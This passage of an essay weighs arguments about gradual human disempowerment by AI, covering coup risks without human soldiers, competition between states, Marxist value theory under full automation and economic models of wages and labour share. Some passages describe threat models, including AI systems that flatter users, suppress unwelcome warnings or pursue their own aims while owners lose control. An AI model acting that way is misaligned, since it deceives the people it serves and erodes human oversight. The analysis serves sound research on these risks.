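Many countries pay pensions to the old and care for people too disabled to work, which shows that people can be protected even when nobody needs their labor. But the taxes and votes behind this support come largely from people who work or expect to grow old, so these cases do not show what would happen if the supporters lost their economic value too.

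The post *The benevolence of the butcher* argues that ten thousand people who owned all the robots could trade with each other and leave everyone else to fend for themselves, and that strikes would then be useless. A commenter replies that labour's 60 percent share of income is not the main reason American democracy survives. The commenter adds that owners also depend on others, because most of what they have is a legal title, which is worth something because courts and police enforce it. A state that can enforce a title can also tax it.

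This is a strong point against the idea that power follows economic usefulness. The best reply is that someone who wants to overthrow a government today has to recruit many people in secret, and any of them might report the plot. As another commenter on the same post says, "An AI army doesn't snitch." The defender of democracy in the exchange grants part of this, and says that formal checks on power would have to become more robust once fewer humans took part in coups, revolts and law enforcement. So the laws could hold, but they would have to replace the check on power that now comes from relying on human soldiers and officials.

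If social systems affect one another, economic losses can damage politics, but a healthy political system can also repair economic losses, for instance by taxing AI and paying the proceeds to citizens. Most democracies enter this process with working elections, so the interaction might keep them stable. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect the damage to spread faster than the repairs, chiefly that AI profits pay for political influence, but they do not measure how fast either spreads.

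### Would competition punish those who keep serving people?

The growth example above depends on the human half growing more slowly than the other half every year. If people could get what they want without slowing growth, their share would stay at 50 percent. Anyone who argues that AI would disempower people therefore has to explain why serving them would slow the growth of a firm or a state.

Drago and Laine borrow a model from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, in which only some ways of organising a society are strong enough to survive rivalry with other states. A new technology can widen people's options and still leave them worse off, if the strongest arrangement it makes possible is one in which most people live badly. Bronze weapons were an early case, because bronze was scarce and a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Cheap iron later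 made large armies of ordinary men the stronger force. Drago and Laine fear that AI would have the same effect as bronze, because a state that paid all its citizens an income out of AI taxes might fall behind one that spent the money on more AI.

The model does not specify how large that disadvantage would be. If keeping everyone comfortable took one percent of a very rich state's output, rivals would gain little by refusing to do the same, but the state would be in trouble if it took half. Drago and Laine admit that great wealth makes the burden lighter, though they reply that neither competition nor greed has a natural stopping point. They are right that wealth has not ended rivalry between states so far. That does not show the rivalry would be close enough for one percent of output to decide it.

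The burden also stops being a disadvantage when every competitor has to carry it. The Staffordshire potters who asked Parliament to limit children's work in 1863 wanted a rule that no competitor could escape. Governments could impose such a rule on firms within their borders, but they would need a treaty to cover competition between states.

An economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the time available for such rules depends on how firms are organised. Where firms mix people and machines, better AI can lower the human share of each firm's workforce continuously. Where an industry has already split into human-only and machine-only firms, a small improvement in AI can suddenly eliminate all the human-only firms because machine production becomes cheaper. This supports the claim that competition can select against firms that employ people, but it does not show that competition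 selects against firms that serve people, since a company with no employees can still make bread for human customers and pay dividends to human owners.

### Would the owners notice?

Davidson agrees that the value of labour could collapse and that power could then pass to a small group of owners, executives and officials. His main objection is that he does not see how the process would disempower that group too, provided that developers have solved alignment, meaning that AI systems do what their users want. He argues that an owner could tell an AI system to make as much money as possible and later spend it on whatever the owner liked. That system would be just as competitive as one that served nobody. A truthful AI adviser would also warn the owner in time if things were going wrong. Davidson guesses that disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as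 either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz is much more worried. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he expects humans to lose control by default, even if developers align AI to its users, because people would voluntarily hand over more and more power.

One reply to Davidson is that an owner can keep a title and lose the power that went with it. British officials still act in the name of the King, who decides very little of what they do. An AI system might likewise run a company or a ministry in the name of a human head who approves what it proposes. But English kings knew their powers were under threat and fought to keep them. Parliament's supporters executed one in 1649, and its allies drove out another in 1688. If owners today would also fight to keep control, a quiet loss becomes less likely, and the open conflict would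 look more like the sudden AI takeover that the argument for gradual loss was meant to avoid assuming.

A better reply is that people can notice a problem without being able to stop it. If the head of a firm sees that the whole industry is doing harm and withdraws the firm, the harm continues. Davidson thinks the leaders could coordinate, because they are few and would deal with each other repeatedly. Game theory supports him under certain conditions. Suppose two states each get 3 a year if both hold back, but a state that breaks the deal gets 5 that year and both get 1 every year afterwards. Holding back is then better for any state that values next year more than half as much as this one. But if a single year of cheating brings a permanent lead worth 5 every year, the other state can no longer deter cheating by threatening to punish it later, and the deal fails. Coordination is therefore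 hardest where AI progress is fast enough to make a brief lead decisive.

Davidson also makes the strongest case he can against his own view. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of states, with hundreds of senior people who would have to agree. Many of them come to believe that handing power to AI is good, partly because that belief justifies what they are already doing. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering AI that gives unwelcome warnings. States cannot verify one another's systems without exposing secrets. Eventually, an owner who wants to compete has to use AI that spends more than 99 percent of its effort on its own aims. Davidson finds this story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. It requires AI to stay somewhat misaligned, and he doubts it would when millions of AI systems could be working on the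 problem. He finds the story even weaker if developers have fully solved alignment.

On the evidence so far, Davidson is more convincing about the people at the top. Nobody has described in comparable detail how a few dozen well-advised owners would lose control of AI that obeys them. His objection gives everyone else little reason for reassurance, because he accepts that most people could lose their economic power.

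He also objects that because the process is gradual, people will understand it better as it unfolds and can respond then. But their means of responding may be shrinking at the same time. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on the output of AI systems and argues that governments should pass it before they lose the incentive to do so. However, the tax would also make the state more dependent on AI revenue, which is the dependence the argument warns about.

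### Would people resist?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the argument on sociological grounds. It uses Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as one of its two main examples of society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička objects that the feedback loops in their scenario only make matters worse, while real societies also produce feedback in the other direction, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back.

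Jedlička argues that beliefs about the future can change it, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and bring it down. Similarly, a widely shared fear of losing control to AI could lead to laws that prevent it. He adds that groups that lose their jobs may form a movement against AI, while those whose income depends on it form another in its defence. He points to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to strikes by American screenwriters over the use of AI. Many of the workers now under threat are skilled professionals, he notes, and may be better able to organise than earlier victims of automation. Institutions also differ, so Europe, China and the United States may adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways.

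The criticism is fair insofar as the story is too smooth. Kulveit and colleagues describe mechanisms, including the four pressures on firms, but most of them push the same way. A reader of their follow-up discussion, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, makes a simpler version of the point, that people "do sometimes consider the consequences and act against local incentives". The ten-hour day in the mills is an example. Many men told inspectors they would accept lower pay for shorter hours.

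The criticism does not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. He also allows that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Such a delay would favour the machines' owners. The screenwriters could bargain over AI because studios still needed their scripts, and a strike begun once the studios no longer needed writers would have cost the studios nothing.

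## The view that capital cannot survive without human labour

Kulveit and colleagues fear that an economy could run without workers and stop serving people. Many Marxists think that such an economy could not be capitalist. They argue that profit comes only from human labour, so owners who replaced every worker with a machine would eliminate their own profits. If they are right, capital will always depend on human labour, and full automation would end its power.

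### Constant capital, variable capital and surplus value

A bakery might spend 50 a day on flour, fuel and wear on its ovens, spend another 50 on wages, and sell its bread for 150. Marx called the first sum constant capital (c), because flour and ovens pass on only the value they already have. He called the wages variable capital (v), because workers can add more value than they cost. The bakers add 100 in a day. They replace their wages in the first half of the working day, and the 50 they add in the second half is surplus value (s). The owner's profit rate is surplus value divided by all the capital spent, s/(c + v), which is 50 percent here.

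Now suppose owners keep spending 100 in total but move money from wages to machines, while workers still produce as much surplus value as they receive in wages.

| Constant capital c | Variable capital v | Surplus value s | Profit rate s/(c + v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Owners could try to make up the loss by getting more out of each remaining worker, but only up to a point. In the second row the workers add 20 of new value, so even if they worked for nothing, the surplus would be 20 on a capital of 90, a profit rate of about 22 percent. With no workers there is no new value to divide. The economist Branko Milanovic applies this to AI in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism from a Marxist, and a neoclassical, point of view*. He concludes that on Marx's theory a wholly automated economy would have a profit rate of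 about zero, and capitalists do not invest for no return.

### Why each firm automates anyway

Marx explained the large profits that highly automated firms often make, which seem to refute the theory, by arguing that firms draw their profits from a common pool. Investors move money from industries with low returns to those with high returns until the returns are roughly equal. At the resulting prices, each industry then earns a profit in proportion to its capital, however few people it employs. The heteconomist blog post *Implications of a Purely Mechanized Economy* gives an example with one industry run entirely by robots and another that also employs people.

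| Industry | c | v | s | Value of output | Selling price | Profit | Profit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 125 | 25 | 25% |
| People and machines | 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 75 | 15 | 25% |
| Both | 120 | 40 | 40 | 200 | 200 | 40 | 25% |

Workers in the second industry produce all the surplus value (40), but their employers keep only 15. The other 25 goes to the owners of the robots, because the robots' output sells for more than its value. In *Once More on Rate and Mass*, the geographer David Harvey quotes Marx as saying that even a capitalist with no employees would profit from the unpaid labour of other people's workers.

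Suppose the second industry then automates too, spending 50 on equipment and 10 on wages, with a surplus of 10. Total capital is still 160, but total surplus value has dropped from 40 to 10, so the profit rate in both industries falls from 25 percent to about 6 percent. No single firm can prevent this by refusing to automate. The first firm to automate has lower costs than its rivals, as the owner of the faster workshop did in Marx's example, and other firms bear most of the loss in shared surplus value.

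Milanovic suggests a way out. Automation might raise demand for things that people do better than machines, such as nursing, sport or fine cooking. An industry with many workers would then grow up beside the automated one and supply it with surplus value. On this view AI firms could be very profitable, but only while plenty of people had jobs elsewhere. (He adds that an economy without wages would also run short of customers, which is a separate argument.)

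### Does the profit rate have to fall?

The drop from 50 to 10 percent in the first table depends on surplus value staying equal to wages. Better methods usually also make the goods workers buy cheaper, which leaves a larger surplus.

A farm that uses and produces only corn can raise its profit rate while cutting its labour by more than half. At first it plants 50 bushels of seed and pays half a bushel an hour for 100 hours of work, then harvests 150 bushels. The surplus is 50 bushels on an outlay of 100, or 50 percent. A new method takes 70 bushels of seed but only 40 hours of work for the same harvest. At the same hourly wage, the outlay is 90 bushels and the surplus is 60, or 67 percent.

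The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved a general version of this result in 1961. If firms adopt only methods that lower their costs at current prices, and real wages do not rise, the general profit rate cannot be lower than before once prices have settled. Andrew Kliman, a Marxist economist, rejects the way the theorem values goods. Kristjanson-Gural's review of Kliman's *Reclaiming Marx's Capital* summarises his objection that Okishio's proof gives inputs and outputs the same price, although firms buy the inputs earlier.

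By Kliman's count, the farm spent 90, because it paid for its seed and labour when corn still cost 1 a bushel. The harvest is worth 110, which is the 70 spent on seed plus 40 for the new hours of work. The profit rate in the first year is 22 percent, well below the earlier 50 percent. If the farming method then stays the same, next year's seed is cheaper and the rate recovers to 38 percent, and eventually to 67 percent. So the rate stays low only if prices keep falling. Partial automation may lower or raise profits, depending on how fast costs fall and what happens to wages. The Marxist argument is stronger in the extreme case where no labour is left.

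### Dmitriev's machines

The best-known objection concerns full automation. Marxists and their critics trace it to the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev, who published an essay on David Ricardo's theory of value in 1898. The economists Kurz and Salvadori explain that Dmitriev derived the profit rate from methods of production and real wages alone, so he did not need to work out surplus value first. In a comment on Kliman's *All Value-Form, No Value-Substance* (2016), Fred Moseley, a Marxist economist who disagrees with this approach, names Dmitriev among the writers who assumed a fully automated economy that still produces more than it uses up.

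Suppose 100 machines make 110 new ones in a year, with no human help, and wear out in the process. Their owner can use or sell ten of the new machines and still start the next year with 100. Under any theory of value, that is a 10 percent return.

In the same figures, if each machine contains x hours of labour, then 110x must equal 100x plus the hours people worked that year. So x is 2 if people worked 20 hours and 0 if they worked none. When x is 0, the machines have no value in Marx's sense and his profit rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, even though the owner has ten more machines than before. The last row of the first table gives a profit rate of zero only because its machines still carry value from earlier human work.

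Adding more kinds of goods doesn't remove the difficulty. Kliman gives the example of an economy without labour that uses up 4 units of one good and 8 of another to produce 10 of each. If each good's price is the same at the end of the year as at the start, the output is worth more than the inputs at any positive prices. According to Kurz and Salvadori, Georg von Charasoff generalised the point in 1910. He found a mix of basic goods that grows without changing its proportions, at a rate equal to the general rate of profit.

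### Wealth without value

Marxists reply that the extra machines are wealth but not value. Marx thought that only labour adds to the value goods have when people produce them for sale. heteconomist stresses that he never claimed labour was the only source of useful things, since animals, machines and nature produce them too.

Moseley accepts that a fully automated economy with a physical surplus is technically possible, but says it could not last under capitalism. In a later comment on Kliman's series, he argues that output prices would fall below input prices. If the first 100 machines cost 1 each and the 110 new ones sell for about 0.91 each, the owner has spent 100 and received 100. Someone who had kept 100 in cash could now buy 110 machines, so producing them made no money.

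This would explain why owners might stop producing, but only if prices fall exactly as fast as output grows. If owners did stop, machines would stop getting cheaper, and whoever started production again could make a profit. Moseley arrives at a total profit of zero because he determines total profit from labour before he works out any prices. A critic who doubts that profit comes from labour has no reason to accept that order of calculation.

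In an email exchange among Marxist economists, Anders compared automated goods to the blueberries in the woods around Oslo. If picking them took no effort, he wrote, they would be free, and nobody would speak of prices or profits. Levy (2007) replied that Marx had never analysed a fully automated economy. The comparison holds only while anyone may enter the woods. An owner who fences them can charge for the berries even though growing them takes no work, and Dmitriev's machines also have owners. In Marx's theory such a charge is rent, paid out of surplus value that workers have produced elsewhere. Without workers, the rent could still come from other owners' goods, as when a mine owner takes machines in exchange for ore.

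For people whose work nobody wants, it matters more who controls the machines than whether the machines have value. The heteconomist post allows for a society after capitalism that distributes its automated output freely, but also for one in which an authority directs production and still makes people work for access to what they need. Neither would be capitalist in Marx's sense, but the second could easily be worse for most people than capitalism. Erik Olin Wright's account of oppression does not depend on Marx's theory of value, so it could still apply after capitalism.

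The theory of value matters more for how an economy might approach full automation. If profits fell as automation spread, investment could dry up before machines could do everything, leaving people out of work in a long slump. In *The Expropriation of Capital* (1969), the Marxist writer Paul Mattick cautions that Marx's model leaves out much of the real economy and that nobody can tell when accumulation will reach its limit. Wars, wasteful spending and political intervention can slow the process. According to Mattick, Marx did not expect capitalism to collapse by itself and thought workers would have to end it by political action. Full automation would therefore also be a problem for Marx's hopes, because workers would lose the leverage they get from being able to stop production.

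### Could machines create value?

The Marxist writer Ian Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, asks what human labour has that machines lack. He imagines a taxi company whose driver is hidden in a box. The company replaces the driver with a robot that costs the same and drives identically. Customers notice nothing and the company's profit does not change, so the robot seems to produce surplus value too.

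He finds most Marxist answers to this puzzle inadequate. Saying that value is a social relation among people only repeats the theory, since costs could also be measured in oil or corn. Another answer is that workers can stop production by striking, but a machine can also stop production by breaking down. A third is that people build the machines, but they have always used earlier machines to do it.

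His own answer is that Marx's theory explains how profits change. Workers can work harder and find better ways of working. Suppose more people start ordering restaurant meals for delivery. Human taxi drivers notice and begin delivering food between fares, while robot drivers go on carrying only passengers. A company with human drivers soon earns more than one with robots, even if both started with the same profit.

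Ian Wright accepts that this describes the machines of his time, but thinks people could in principle build machines that learn and adapt as they do. He expects a stage of "hybrid capital", when machines can produce surplus value until they become obsolete. This concession greatly weakens the argument. A robot that cannot notice a new market resembles the AI of 2021 more than that of 2026, and under full automation machines would by definition notice new markets and invent things too. If labour creates value because people can adapt, then machines that adapt equally well would also create it, and profit could continue without human work.

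A Marxist could avoid this conclusion by tying value to the wage contract. Workers own their capacity to work and sell it, while a robot is itself property and sells nothing. But then the claim that machines create no value depends on property law and depends little on what machines can do. If courts allowed AI systems to own themselves and hire themselves out, those systems would count as workers under this definition.

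### *Inhuman Power*

Some Marxists think that capital might free itself from people. In *Inhuman Power*, Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff (2019) argue that AI is on course to make humanity obsolete, or to turn it into a species of enhanced workers who labour for wages until the end of the universe. They see communist revolution as the only escape. In the second future, capital still depends on human effort, though of a much altered kind.

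Nick Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors expect AI to become a "general condition of production", Marx's term for the facilities that all businesses in a period rely on. In an interview with DigiLabour, Dyer-Witheford compares it with canals, railways and electric power. The large technology companies want to sell AI over the internet to firms that cannot operate without it. According to a passage quoted in Khreiche's book review (2020), the aim is to give capital "unprecedented independence from labour". A firm that could rent a skill whenever it wanted would no longer have to keep the people who have it. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors note that this also applies to the people who build AI, from data scientists to the low-paid workers who clean the data, since their product may replace them.

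As infrastructure, AI reduces capital's dependence on workers' skill and may reduce its dependence on their effort, but someone still has to produce the surplus value. The book's third chapter considers whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might take over that role entirely. The authors question Marx's assumption that only humans do creative work, drawing on studies of animals and on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. If general AI arrived, they write, people might become "outdated hardware" for capital. They conclude that capital might survive without human labour because machines could do the work that produces surplus value.

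Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors also draw on the philosopher Nick Land, who published "The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence" in 2014. Land holds that capitalism and AI are heading for the same end, because markets keep rewarding whatever makes production more intelligent and less reliant on people. He is a right accelerationist, meaning that he wants this process to go faster. Left accelerationists, such as Nick Srnicek and Aaron Bastani, hope to take over capitalism's machines and use them to build a society with little work. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors take the future Land describes seriously but regard it as a catastrophe to prevent. They think the left accelerationists are too optimistic. Dyer-Witheford warns those who hope AI will free humans from capital that it may instead allow capital to do without humans.

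Abstract domination explains part of what Land describes, since competition can push every owner towards machines even if none of them wants a world without workers. But a long trend towards replacing people does not show that everyone will eventually be replaced, and governments and owners have reasons to stop before they are replaced too. Land mostly asserts that outcome, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe how each step towards it might happen.

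Khreiche admires the book but finds its treatment of the environment cursory. This is a real gap because an economy that no longer needed workers would still need energy and materials. Other writers on the left, such as Astra Taylor, stress how much hidden human work goes into supposedly automated systems. The book agrees that employers use talk of automation to frighten workers, but argues that Taylor underestimates the technology. Dyer-Witheford called general AI mostly science fiction in 2019, and Khreiche placed it in a "largely fictional realm" in 2020. Given the progress since then, that is no longer a good reason to dismiss the book's third chapter.

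### Surplus population

Marx called people whom capital cannot profitably employ a surplus population. They are surplus to employers' needs, though there may be plenty of food and land for all of them. In *Secular Immiseration*, Moraitis uses the idea to explain insecure work today, and thinks forecasts of robots suddenly destroying most jobs are greatly exaggerated.

Moraitis argues that a firm buys a machine only if it costs less than the wages it saves, so the machine-makers cannot employ everyone their machines displace. The rest of the displaced workers find jobs only if capital grows, and this gets harder as wages become a smaller share of total capital. To pay the same wage bill, capital has to grow by 11 percent if that share falls from 50 to 45 percent, but it has to double if the share falls from 10 to 5 percent. New industries and economic booms can create enough jobs for a while,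 but Moraitis argues that the new industries also automate and the booms get shorter. He expects more people to end up in temporary, part-time or informal work, with less chance of getting out of it.

The economist Aaron Benanav describes much the same conditions but blames slow growth, which he traces to excess capacity in manufacturing since the 1970s. Moraitis replies that rising productivity itself slows growth, because an hour of work produces more goods but no more value, so firms have to sell ever more goods to earn the same profit. This reply depends on Marx's theory of value. The arithmetic about jobs doesn't, but it does assume that wages keep shrinking as a share of capital, which Milanovic's labour-intensive industry might prevent.

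The reserve army that Peschanski pointed to is useful to employers only while they are hiring. Mattick argues that people whom capital can never employ drop out of production and, in effect, out of society. Under full automation, everyone who works for a living would be in that position, because there would be no jobs left for the unemployed to compete for.

Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, gives a Marxist reason to think capitalism will not reach full automation. People who lose their jobs to machines become desperate enough to work for very little, so firms have less reason to buy expensive robots. In the earlier bargaining example, the firm would not hire a worker who could earn 80 a day elsewhere, because a machine cost only 40. If the worker has no other offer and will accept 35, the firm hires the worker instead.

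Wages cannot stay below what it costs to keep a person alive, but the cost of a machine has no such floor. If a worker's food and housing cost 30 a day and a machine can do the same work for 20, the firm would pay a worker no more than 20, which is too little to live on. Liu contrasts Marx with Ricardo, who thought mass unemployment caused by machines was a serious possibility. Ricardo saw that owners' profits could keep rising while the demand for workers fell, and that displaced workers might then depend for jobs on what the owners chose to spend on servants or wars.

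## The view that people will stay wanted as workers

Many economists today expect AI to leave people with much more to do than the servants' work Ricardo had in mind. They argue that hiring someone can be profitable even when a machine is better at the job, that a few tasks machines cannot do may hold back all the others, and that buyers will keep wanting people to provide some things. If they are right, capital's dependence on human work could shrink for a long time without disappearing.

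### Comparative advantage

A person can earn a living alongside a machine that is better at everything, as long as there are too few machines to do everything. Suppose a robot can check 100 contracts or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can check one contract or cook two meals. In the time it takes to cook one meal, the robot could have checked ten contracts, but the person could have checked only half of one. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in cooking. The robot's owner therefore gains by keeping it on contracts and buying meals from people for fewer than ten checked contracts each. At four contracts a meal, a person who cooks earns the equivalent of eight checked contracts an hour, when they could have checked only one themselves.

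The economist Philip Trammell applies the idea to AI in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He writes that in the simplest model, wages would rise once machines can do everything people can, unless machines are better at everything by the same proportion. He compares human workers to Italians, who earn more than they would if they were the only people in the world.

The person in the example earns so much because robots are scarce. If owners build enough robots to check every contract and also cook, a meal will cost no more than a tenth of an hour of robot time. A person who cooks for an hour then earns a fifth of what it costs to run a robot for an hour, and that wage falls as robots get cheaper. This need not make the cook poor, because the things robots make get cheaper too, so an hour's work still buys two meals.

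It can make the cook poor if meals require something that robots cannot multiply, such as land. Suppose a field that feeds one person rents for 3,000 a year, and the person earns 10,000. The owner of a data centre then offers 15,000 a year to cover the field with solar panels. Anyone who wants to grow food there now has to charge more than the person earns. An employer would still gain from hiring the person at 10,000, so comparative advantage still holds, but the wage no longer keeps the person alive. Liu's argument about cheap machines took the cost of living as given, but here the machines' demand for land raises it. Similarly, working horses could still pull a plough after the tractor arrived, but farmers had better uses for the land that grew their feed.

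Trammell himself thinks wages could fall to zero. He also distinguishes wages from labour's share of income. Italians earn good wages but receive a small part of the world's income. Likewise, people could earn more than they do today while machine owners receive nearly all income.

### Bottleneck tasks

Some tasks may stay beyond machines for years, and these can become more valuable as everything around them gets cheaper. Suppose a law firm's clients spend half their money on drafting and half on arguments in court, and that people do both. AI then takes over the drafting. What happens to the lawyers' income depends on how far clients will use extra drafting in place of time in court. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI developer Anthropic, assume that people substitute one task for another only weakly. In their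 model, when a task gets 1 percent cheaper relative to others, buyers use about half a percent more of it relative to others, so they end up spending less on it. Applied to the law firm, that assumption gives these figures:

| Cost of AI drafting, compared with a person's | Share of spending on AI drafting | Share of spending on people in court |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the same | 50% | 50% |
| A quarter | 33% | 67% |
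| A sixteenth | 20% | 80% |
| A hundredth | 9% | 91% |

People received all of the money before AI arrived. They lose half of it as soon as AI becomes slightly cheaper than they are, when clients have saved almost nothing, but regain most of it as AI gets cheaper still. On this account, the worst AI for workers is the kind barely good enough to replace them, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so" automation.

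This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that buyers don't easily substitute one task for another. If they do, they shift their spending towards the cheap task, and Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of how easily buyers substitute vary widely. The second assumption, used in the table, is that AI never learns to argue in court, or that the law never lets it. Under full automation, there are no bottleneck tasks left for people to do.

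Human work can also remain a bottleneck when very few people do it. The economist Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2017, when it had a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of its work. He had earlier been a junior member of the council under President Clinton, and thinks AI could do 95 percent of that job. The other 5 percent included fetching a new tie for Joseph Stiglitz. The chair's job, by contrast, consisted largely of briefing the President, testifying to Congress and sitting in meetings. Furman adds that seniority doesn't protect people, since junior staff at the National Economic Council, a neighbouring office that hires similar people, are probably safer than many senior economists at his old one. The junior staff spend their time running meetings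 and building coalitions.

In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a happier outcome: if AI does 90 percent of a job, people can spend all their time on the remaining 10 percent and produce about ten times as much (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). For all of them to keep their jobs, demand for their work has to grow tenfold too. A law firm might find more clients by charging less, but the Council of Economic Advisers can't, because it advises only the President.

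### Concerts, carers and other human-intrinsic goods

Buyers may want a person to do the work even when a machine could do it perfectly. Trammell calls goods "human-intrinsic" when human work is part of what people are paying for, such as a concert by human musicians. He shows that even a mild taste for such goods could in principle keep labour's share of income high.

In his example, a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods they consume and L the quantity of human-intrinsic goods. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction, and human-intrinsic goods, such as concerts, only up to one. The supply of human-intrinsic goods stays at one unit per person, while machines can make more and more of everything else. Eventually people have so many machine-made goods that doubling the quantity would add little satisfaction,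 so they bid for concert tickets instead. The middle column below shows where their spending goes.

| Machine-made goods per person | Spending on human goods, if inventors create no new kinds of machine-made goods | Spending on human goods, if new kinds keep pace with quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 12% | 5% |
| 4 | 33% | 2% |
| 8 | 93% | 1% |

Human goods are also a luxury in this model. Suppose there are five units of machine-made goods and one unit of human goods per person. At the resulting prices, someone with a third of the average income buys no human goods. Someone with the average income spends about half of it on human goods, and someone with ten times the average spends about four fifths.

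Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero, mainly because of invention. The last column of the table represents invention using another version of his formula. When new products raise the maximum satisfaction that money can buy, people do not tire of machine-made goods. People in Mongolia came to want cars and smartphones, though an economist there in the year 1000 could have argued that they would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and would then spend everything on singers. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over 50 percent of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20 percent today because other firms kept inventing alternatives.

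Trammell also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer's study of the recent American economy. Hubmer found that richer households do spend more of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to make, and that capital goods have become relatively cheaper. Both should have raised the labour share, but it fell because firms kept finding new uses for capital.

Lack of time could also limit demand for goods and services that people provide. A concert takes an evening, and if machines offer a much better way to spend it, people might not attend the concert even if it were free. These goods and services would also compete for money with other scarce things, such as natural beaches. Rival armies or litigants may each want to outspend the other, however much they already have. Some rich people may prefer to add to their fortunes rather than buy anything, and their share of the wealth will grow.

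Human-intrinsic goods also start from a low base. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American GDP, and wages in the sector come to less than 0.6 percent of GDP. Care and teaching would add much more, but it is hard to know how much of what people pay for a nurse is for having a human provide the care.

Trammell admits that most of this is argument by analogy, and that people may always prefer watching Magnus Carlsen play chess to watching any machine. His reasoning is convincing about the labour share but has less bearing on employment. Even a tiny share of a vast economy could pay many musicians well. It could also go almost entirely to a few stars, a possibility raised in Forethought's essay.

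### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues combine several of these forces in one model of the American economy, which divides workers into two groups. About 62 percent work in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), where AI can do some of the tasks. The rest, from electricians to cleaners, do work that AI does not directly affect. Workers displaced from the first group have to look for jobs in the second, which takes time.

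The paper presents three scenarios but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30 percent of all tasks by the start of 2030, which is equal to about half of today's cognitive work. It does 90 percent of those tasks without a human worker, and no new tasks appear for people to do.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
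| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

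If GDP without AI is 100, workers get 60 and owners get 40. In the extreme scenario GDP is 132.4, and workers get 45.2 percent of it, or 59.8. Workers as a whole therefore receive almost the same as they would without AI, while owners receive 72.6 instead of 40. (The small gain for workers in the table comes from adding up the two groups' wages separately.) Total wages in cognitive occupations fall by 31 percent. Other workers gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose, because their work has become the bottleneck.

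Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, takes this as confirmation that a falling labour share need not mean falling labour income. He also thinks the paper makes the adjustment look too hard, because a retiring accountant does not have to retrain as a nurse if a young person becomes a nurse instead of an accountant. He concedes that this will not help much by 2030 but says it would over ten years. When he ran the model over a ten-year period, workers as a whole were worse off only in the modest scenario.

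The stability of labour income depends heavily on the assumption about how quickly owners can add computers, buildings and other capital. Korinek and colleagues rerun the extreme scenario with different values. If capital is much harder to add, GDP rises by 21.3 percent and the labour share falls to 41.2 percent, which leaves workers with about 17 percent less than without AI. If owners can add any amount at the usual return, GDP rises by 43.3 percent, the labour share is 49.1 percent and workers get about 17 percent more. They chose a value between these, and say it is higher than five years of saving at past rates would imply, because investors around the world finance computing and firms can build it quickly.

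The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why the paper stops at 2030. That makes Tabarrok's ten-year version hard to rely on. In the extreme scenario, electricians and cleaners gain because machines cannot yet do their jobs. If robots could do those jobs, these workers would be displaced too, with no other group of workers to join.

### Is stable income the same as stable leverage?

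Workers could earn as much as before and still have less power over their employers. Imagine a firm that takes in 100 a day after paying for materials. It pays 60 in wages and its owner keeps 40. A strike that stops all production costs the owner 40 a day.

With the extreme scenario's figures, the firm takes in 132 a day, still pays 60 in wages and leaves the owner 72. If AI can keep half of production going without the staff, the firm takes in 66 a day during a strike and pays no wages. The strike then costs the owner only 6 a day, and the workers' power to hurt the firm almost disappears. If the staff do a bottleneck task and nothing works without them, the strike costs the owner 72 a day, and their power nearly doubles.

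In the extreme scenario, structural power would probably shift from people who work at desks to people who work with their hands. Nearly 18 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed, so an office could replace strikers with job seekers as well as with AI. Electricians would be scarce, and the data centres would need them. Manual workers would keep this power until robots could do their jobs too.

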